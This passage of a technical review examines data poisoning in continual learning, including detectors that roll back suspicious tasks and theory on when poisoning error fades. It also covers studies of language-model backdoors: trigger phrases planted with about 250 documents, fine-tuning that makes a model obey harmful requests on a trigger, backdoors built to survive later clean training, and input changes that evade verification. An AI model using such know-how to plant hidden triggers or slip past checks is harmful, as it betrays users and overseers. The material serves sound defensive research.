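The other four attacks use PGD and need the model or a good approximation of it. When they perturbed the victim task's own training images, accuracy on that task fell close to zero. Poisoning the preceding task had mixed effects, and in some runs accuracy on the victim task rose.

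### Filters need a clean majority

Most defences against poisoning are designed for an attacker who controls a small part of the training data. This is reasonable in ordinary training, where one provider rarely supplies much of a large data set. But a continual learner trains on one task at a time, and one provider may supply all the data for a task.

An outlier filter like those in the *PACOL* tests compares each image with the others in its class. If one image in 100 is blurred, the class average is sharp and the blurred image lies far from it. If all 100 are blurred, the average is blurred too, and a filter that removes the five most distant images leaves 95 poisoned ones. If 95 are blurred and five are sharp, the filter is likely to remove the five clean images. More robust statistics don't solve the problem, because even a median becomes unreliable once half the values are false.

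Checking accuracy on held-out data fails for a similar reason. The developer has no independent clean sample of a new task, so the held-out images must come from the provider's data. They carry the same corruption, so the learner does reasonably well on them. On clean Tiny ImageNet images from the poisoned task, accuracy was 75.8% without an attack and 43.5% with BASE, but the developer would not see this drop.

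### Undoing a poisoned task

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence that accepts or rejects a whole task instead of individual images. Before each task, the developer saves the model's parameters, then trains on the task and tests for poison. If the test is positive, the developer restores the saved parameters and skips the task.

The test measures how far training moved the network's internal activations:

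1. Run the task's images through the network as it was before training and as it is afterwards.
2. In each layer, average the activations over the images, and take the distance between the two averages.
3. Add up the distances layer by layer and plot the running total.
4. Draw a line from the first point to the last and measure its angle above the horizontal.
5. Flag the task if the angle exceeds a threshold.

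To set the threshold, the developer takes one early task known to be clean, trains on it several times with different random seeds, and calculates the angle each time. The threshold can be the largest of these angles or some percentile. The test needs a copy of the network from before training and one trusted task, but no old data or clean sample of the new task. In the experiments, the trusted task had the same number of classes as the tasks under test.

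Suppose a network has ten layers and a clean task moves the average activations by 0.5 in each. The running total rises from 0.5 to 5 over nine steps, so the slope is 0.5 and the angle is about 27°. If a poisoned task moves the average activations by 0.8 in each layer, the slope is 0.8 and the angle is about 39°. The angle depends only on the sum of the distances after the first layer, so the test in effect checks whether a task changed the network more than the trusted one did.

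### False alarms and missed attacks

Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector on tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes. They describe the test set as 92% clean, but their percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, which would make it 69% clean. The proportion of clean tasks affects the share of alarms that are false, so the last column below shows the share of correct alarms recalculated for a stream in which 8% of tasks are poisoned.

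| Threshold | Attack | Attacks caught | Clean tasks flagged | Correct alarms if 8% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | BASE | 80% | 2.2% | 76% |
| Largest clean angle | BAIT | 60% | 2.2% | 70% |
| 90th percentile | BASE | 85% | 2.2% | 77% |
| 90th percentile | BAIT | 70% | 2.2% | 73% |
| 75th percentile | BASE | 95% | 20% | 29% |
| 75th percentile | BAIT | 80% | 20% | 26% |

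With the largest clean angle as the threshold, the detector misses two BAIT attacks in five. Lowering the threshold to the 75th percentile catches more, but about three-quarters of the alarms would then be false. The 2.2% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from a single error in 45 clean tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 12%.

A bigger problem is that all the clean test tasks came from the same collection as the trusted task. The detector responds to large changes in the network, which harmless data can also cause. If a learner trained on everyday photographs receives its first X-rays or pencil drawings, its activations may have to change a lot, and the developer would then roll back a clean task. Retrying with more X-rays would probably raise the same alarm, so the learner might never learn the new domain, even though continual learning is meant for learning new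 kinds of data. More classes or longer training could also increase the angle. The obvious check would be a clean task from another domain, which Pawlak and colleagues did not test.

They also report how often the detector is right, but not the final accuracy of a learner that uses it. A missed attack does its full damage, and a false alarm makes the learner lose everything it would have gained from that task.

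### Language models updated in stages

Developers also train language models in stages, often on data from outside sources, so an attacker could plausibly poison a single stage. But the best-known recent result on poisoning language models concerns a harm other than forgetting.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. One hundred such documents were too few to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 250 were enough for every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

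When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These experiments measured backdoors and degraded output, not forgetting of earlier tasks. In the fine-tuning runs, the models still behaved normally without the trigger and scored about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests. A near-constant number of poisoned examples also may not be enough to cause forgetting. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the backdoor. Poison that causes forgetting has to change the response to ordinary inputs, and clean examples can correct that change. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, the share of the task that the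 attacker corrupted made a large difference.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on forgetting. It treats safety training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests, as the first task and a customer's fine-tuning data as the second. In the poisoned runs, 10% of the customer's examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the share of harmful test prompts that LLaMA2-7B answered harmfully after clean and poisoned fine-tuning. DER replays stored examples along with the model's earlier outputs.

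| Safeguard | Math, clean / poisoned (%) | Film reviews, clean / poisoned (%) | Code, clean / poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 / 76.7 | 6.2 / 78.3 | 46.4 / 86.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 16.6 | 1.6 / 15.0 | 0.4 / 6.8 |
| DER | 0.5 / 2.3 | 0.7 / 5.9 | 0.5 / 1.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 2.7 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 4.3 / 4.3 |

These numbers need to be compared with the clean runs. Without a safeguard, fine-tuning on harmless math problems alone undid most of the safety training, and poison added only 11 points. On film reviews, the poison caused nearly all the damage.

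A-GEM protected the model almost completely on clean data but much less well on poisoned data, even though the safety examples in its memory were clean. Harmful updates can therefore get past its gradient check in a language model too. DER protected the model better against poisoning, even when 30% of the math data was harmful. However, it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. With 10% poison, the model refused 14.4% of them, compared with 1.3% without a safeguard. LwF's figures are identical in the clean and poisoned runs for all three tasks, which suggests a copying error. With 20% poison in the math data, LwF's rate of harmful answers rose to 55.6%.

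Alssum and colleagues point out that this poison does more than cause forgetting, because it contradicts what the model learned earlier. Teaching a model to answer requests it used to refuse resembles the label flipping in the *PACOL* experiments. This kind of attack doesn't show that an attacker could erase a skill with correct examples of another task, as Pawlak and colleagues did with images.

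Searches of preprints and the wider web found no 2026 experiment that poisons one stage of a language model's fine-tuning to make it forget earlier tasks. Researchers working on staged training have mostly studied whether planted behavior lasts. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) choose a trigger whose training gradient points in a similar direction to a normal task's, so that later clean training reinforces the backdoor. When they fine-tuned a model on clean film reviews, a standard backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while theirs stayed at 100%. They also argue that methods for preventing forgetting help preserve the backdoor.

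The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) divides work on poisoned instruction data into research on triggers and persistence and research on transfer between languages and tasks. Existing attacks on a whole task add something to a language model's answers. In *PoisonForge* (2026), the attacker makes a model insert chosen content, without a trigger, whenever it performs one kind of task, while it behaves normally on others. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which covers auditing models for this kind of poison, considers attackers who plant a particular name, a sentence or any member of a category. All of these attacks can succeed without making the model worse at an earlier task.

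## 2026: what can be proved about attack and defence

Experiments can test only the attacks that someone has thought of, so a learner that withstands them may still be unsafe. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead assume an attacker who makes the best possible use of a given budget. They prove when the error this attacker causes in a regularization-based learner must fade as tasks accumulate, and when it may persist.

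### The learner, the attacker and the defender

The learner uses the same penalty as EWC and SI, but with a matrix Hₜ in place of a separate importance weight for each parameter. It defends itself by choosing Hₜ for each task. A value near zero lets it fit the new data almost freely, and an infinite value makes it reject the task.

The attacker knows the current model and the current task's clean data, and adds poison to that data. The squared size of the poison, summed over the whole data set, may be at most M on average. The defender sees the resulting data but doesn't know which tasks contain poison. Neither side has access to old data or future tasks.

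Hu and Duan treat this as a zero-sum game. The attacker tries to raise the excess risk, which is the model's expected loss over all tasks so far minus that of the best single model. At each task, the defender chooses the Hₜ that minimises this risk against the worst poison within the budget. Neither side can compute the risk without the old data, so Hu and Duan use an approximation that is exact for a quadratic loss.

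The convergence theorems need stronger assumptions. Every clean label must be a linear function of the input plus independent noise with variance σ², the true parameters w* must be the same for all tasks, and the attacker can change only the labels. The excess risk is then the expected squared distance between the learned parameters and w*, and the learner converges if this distance shrinks to zero as the number of tasks T grows.

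This setting comes from *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studies it without an attacker. The paper gives a penalty, built from the accumulated curvature of the earlier tasks' losses, that does about as well as fitting all the data at once. For tasks of equal size, this penalty is nearly the same as a version of Online EWC.

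When all tasks share one w*, they never conflict, so only noise, poison and gaps in the data can cause errors. A good BWT also doesn't imply convergence, because if an attacker poisons every task in the same way from the start, the learner may be equally wrong throughout and have a BWT of zero.

### Three distinctions between attacks

Hu and Duan classify attacks by how they grow with T:

- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed limit.
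- It is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly or not at all.
- It is shifted if the poison pushes the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if it averages out to zero.

| Poisoned tasks | Size of the poison | Consistent shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
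| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Convergence if the learner verifies tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Convergence, with less error under a tailored penalty |

A single experiment can't show whether an attack is infrequent or frequent. If 10 of 100 tasks are poisoned, the attacker could be poisoning ten tasks however long the sequence is, which is infrequent, or 10% of all tasks, which is frequent.

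### Attacks that no penalty can overcome

The proof of the limit uses a model with one parameter and one label per task. A clean label is yₜ = w* + noise, and with penalty strength hₜ the learner's new value is

wₜ = (yₜ + hₜwₜ₋₁) / (1 + hₜ)

If the attacker adds 0.5 to every label, the learner's value approaches w* + 0.5 as it takes in more tasks. A very strong penalty would prevent this, but the learner would then keep whatever error it started with. No choice of penalty solves the problem, because the poisoned labels look exactly like clean labels for a true value of w* + 0.5.

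Poison that doesn't shift the average label needs a large variance to do lasting harm. The learned value is a weighted average of the labels, and its noise is lowest when all T tasks have equal weight. With equal weights, random poison with variance M in every task adds M/T to the expected squared error. If M stays at 100, the added error falls from 1 after 100 tasks to 0.01 after 10,000, whereas it stays at 1 if M equals T.

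The paper's abstract states that "no defense succeeds" in these cases, but the theorem is narrower. It shows that for some problems no learner of this kind is guaranteed to converge, and in the proof the attacker poisons every task. Suppose instead that the attacker poisons only 10% of the tasks, which still counts as frequent, and that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A learner that stored all the labels and took their median would in the long run be wrong by at most about 0.14σ, however far the attacker moved the poisoned labels. The error would not reach zero, but it might be small enough not to matter. Hu and Duan's model excludes this learner because the learner remembers more than its last parameters.

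Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, prove guarantees of this weaker kind. Their attacker watches the learner and, with a fixed probability, replaces each data point as it arrives. They calculate an upper limit on the long-run average loss, rather than asking for convergence, for mean estimation and linear classifiers.

### Checking each task against the one before

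For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification. An obvious check would be to flag any task that moves the parameters unusually far. However, a clean task also moves them far when it corrects a model that earlier poison has displaced. Their score removes the influence of everything before the last two tasks:

1. The learner trains on task t as usual.
2. It takes the last two changes in its parameters, wₜ − wₜ₋₁ and wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂.
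3. It multiplies each change by a matrix computed from the penalties and the curvature of the two tasks' losses. Hu and Duan choose these matrices so that the effect of wₜ₋₂ cancels when the learner subtracts one result from the other.
4. The length of the difference is the score dₜ.
5. If dₜ exceeds a threshold, the learner returns to the parameters and penalty it had two tasks ago. It discards both tasks because the score doesn't reveal which one was poisoned.

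In the one-parameter model, the score reduces to the difference between the two labels:

dₜ = |(1 + hₜ)(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − hₜ₋₁(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)| = |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|

The threshold is σ√(2T/φ), where φ is the highest acceptable chance of any false alarm in a completely clean run.

Suppose the true value is 2, σ is 0.1, T is 100 and φ is 10%, which gives a threshold of about 4.5. The penalty strength equals the number of earlier tasks, so the learned value is the average of the labels so far. After eight tasks it is 2.000.

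| Task | Label | Learned value | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, clean | 2.1 | 2.011 | – | Keep |
| 10, clean | 1.9 | 2.000 | 0.2 | Keep |
| 11, shifted by 10 | 12.0 | 2.909 | 10.1 | Return to 2.011 |

The poison moved the learned value by only 0.9 because the penalty absorbed most of the shift, but the score shows almost the full shift. The learner also forgets task 10, which was clean.

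### Why the surviving poison fades

If the attacker poisons K tasks, the theorem bounds the expected squared error by a multiple of K²/(φT). It assumes that the model is linear, that the attacker poisons only the labels, and that K stays fixed as T grows. The defender must know σ² and an upper limit on the size of w*, and use the penalty from Zhao and colleagues. A fixed share of the tasks must also contain information about each direction in parameter space. If extreme noise is rare enough, a stricter threshold allows K to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than T.

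The proof starts from the fact that shifting K labels by Δ moves the average of T labels by KΔ/T. The check removes shifts above the threshold, which grows with √T, so the shifts that pass move the average by at most a multiple of K/√T. The square of that movement is at most a multiple of K²/T. In the example, a shift of 4 would pass the check at task 11 and move the learned value from 2.00 to 2.36. By task 100, the same shift would account for an error of only 0.04.

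By the same arithmetic, averaging alone can handle many attacks that count as unbounded. If M grows in proportion to T, each shift grows with √T, and a fixed number of them average out even without a check. The check matters when the shifts grow as fast as T or faster.

Convergence can still leave a large error. One shift just below the threshold adds 2σ²/(φT) to the squared error. With φ at 10%, this is 20 times the squared error of a clean run for any T. The threshold is so high because it has to work for noise of any shape. If the noise in the example were known to be normally distributed, a threshold of about 0.47 would keep the same limit on false alarms.

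The proof also seems to miss some attacks that poison two tasks in a row. It bounds a surviving shift by its effect on the next task's score, but poison in the next task can cancel that effect. Suppose the attacker adds the same huge shift to the first two tasks in the one-parameter model. Their labels agree, so task 2 passes. Task 3 is clean and disagrees with task 2, so the learner returns to its value after task 1, which contains the shift. The shift can be any size, so the error need not fade. The theorem therefore appears to need another condition, such as a clean task between any two poisoned ones.

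A similar difficulty arises with many parameters. The score compares two tasks only in the directions that both cover. The proof applies to the next task that would best expose the poison, but the actual next task may contain no data in the affected direction.

### Noise in every task

Rejecting suspicious tasks does not help if the attacker poisons every task. For bounded noise without a shift, averaging already makes the error fade, and Hu and Duan add a "robust feature defence" to reduce it further. In the linear game, the attacker uses the whole budget on the direction where label noise moves the parameters most. The defender responds by adjusting the penalty in the most vulnerable directions until they are equally sensitive.

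Under the penalty from Zhao and colleagues, the attack eventually adds about M/(Tγ) to the squared error in a direction, where γ measures how much information each task contains about that direction. The added error is 10,000 times as large when γ is 0.01 as when it is 100. Hu and Duan prove that their penalty improves on this in a special case where the set of protected directions never changes. When M is fixed, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T under both penalties, so the "fast convergence" Hu and Duan claim reflects a smaller constant rather than a faster rate.

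### What the experiments add

Hu and Duan test both defences on photographs, under conditions that differ from those of the theorems. They shuffle the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and split them into 100 tasks of 500 images each. Every task therefore has roughly the same mix of classes, which fits the theory but causes little ordinary forgetting. They measure accuracy on the full test set after each task but do not report BWT.

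On CIFAR-100, the learner trains only a linear classifier on the 768 features that a pretrained network extracts from each image. On CIFAR-10, it trains a small convolutional network from scratch. The baselines are EWC without the new defences, iCaRL (a learner that stores examples) and a run without an attack.

In the test of verification, the attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks. The learner flagged a task if its score was more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five, a rule of thumb that replaced the theorem's threshold. This rule caught all the attacks on both data sets, and on CIFAR-100 the learner's accuracy stayed comparable to that of the clean run. EWC and iCaRL learned more slowly under attack. Hu and Duan show the accuracies only as curves, so the benefit is hard to quantify.

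The CIFAR-100 attack was also very easy to detect. It added 10 to every feature of every image in a poisoned task, for a total squared size of 38.4 million, whereas M was 2,000 in the test of noise in every task. The detection results therefore provide little evidence about smaller shifts. Hu and Duan report neither a false-alarm rate nor a comparison with a simpler detector, such as one that compares the average features of successive tasks. The attack also changed the inputs, while the convergence theorem covers only labels.

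With optimized noise in every CIFAR-100 task, the robust feature defence learned faster and lost less accuracy than EWC. These tests had no noise control. The new penalty also did better than EWC in a simulation that fits the linear theory more closely, with eight parameters and ten tasks, averaged over 500 runs.

### New kinds of task

The assumption of a single true model excludes many of the cases continual learning is meant to handle. In the worked example, a clean task with a true value of 12 would produce the same label as the poisoned task, so the learner would discard it. The detector from Pawlak and colleagues has the same weakness when a clean task differs greatly from the trusted one.

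Zhao and colleagues expect their results to hold, with an extra error term, if the tasks' true parameters differ slightly, but warn that continual learning may not work at all if they differ greatly. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) allows several true models and label noise, but no attacker chooses that noise. Handling both differing tasks and an attacker would require a limit on how much honest tasks can differ, since an attacker can imitate any change that the defender must accept.

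### Deep networks

Hu and Duan give two reasons why linear results should apply to deep networks. First, extremely wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, because their parameters barely move from their starting values. Second, many continual learners train only a linear layer on top of a frozen network, as in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

There is good evidence against relying on the first reason. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested predictions from the theory of very wide networks on practical networks. The predictions failed, including in continual learning. A standard guarantee holds only if one of their measures of departure from linear behaviour stays below 0.5. The measure exceeded 0.5 even in a shallow network ten million units wide, and by many orders of magnitude in an image classifier.

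*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds that task similarity controls a transition from nearly linear behaviour with little forgetting to a regime in which the network changes its internal features and forgets a lot, so the linear theory is least reliable when forgetting is severe.

Freezing the network avoids this problem but also rules out some of the attacks. Freezing the shared layers would have stopped BrainWash in most of its experiments, because the poison acted only through those layers. The verification result on CIFAR-10, where the whole network was trainable, is encouraging, but it is one experiment and no theorem supports it.

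### Learners with an episodic memory

None of the theorems covers replay or gradient constraints, and the experiments with iCaRL gave mixed results. iCaRL did better than EWC with ten poisoned tasks, which Hu and Duan attribute to the clean examples in its memory. It did much worse than the regularization-based learners with optimized noise in every task, and Hu and Duan think this is because it had no penalty to limit its response to the noise. The memory held only five images per class on CIFAR-100 and ten on CIFAR-10, so a larger one might change the comparison.

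A memory would allow defences that the model excludes, such as taking the median over all past tasks, but poisoned examples can end up in the memory too. Theorists have begun to study memory in continual learning, for example in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) and *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026), but these papers analyse forgetting between tasks without an attacker.

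### Attackers with a pixel budget

Most attacks in earlier experiments don't change the labels and change each pixel by at most ε, so the poison is bounded in Hu and Duan's terms. A CIFAR-10 task of 500 images has 1,536,000 pixel values, so an ε of 0.1 limits the squared size of the poison to 15,360, however many tasks follow. The attacker in *PACOL* poisons two tasks, and the attackers in BrainWash and in Pawlak and colleagues' work usually poison one, so these attacks also count as infrequent if that number stays fixed. But a guarantee about large T is of little use after five tasks. In the one-parameter model, shifting the last of five labels still moves the average by a fifth of the shift.

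Altering the inputs also gets around a protection that the theorem assumes, because it corrupts the curvature and the penalty built from it. Both stay correct when the attacker changes only labels.

Suppose the worked example has one pixel with a value of 0.1, so the clean label is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the noise in the labels is 0.01. After ten tasks, the learned parameter is again 2.00. At task 11, the attacker uses an ε of 0.3 to raise the pixel to 0.4 and leaves the label unchanged. The altered example implies a parameter of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A task's weight grows with the square of its input, so this task counts as much as 16 clean ones and pulls the learned parameter down to 1.08.

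Verification does not catch the attack, because its score is about 1.4, below the threshold of about 3.3 for this pair of tasks. A label shift with the same immediate effect would have been caught, with a score of about 10 against a threshold of 4.5. The penalty then protects the corrupted value as if it had been learned from 26 clean tasks. After 89 more clean tasks, the learned value is still only 1.79, an error about 20 times as large as the typical error from noise alone.
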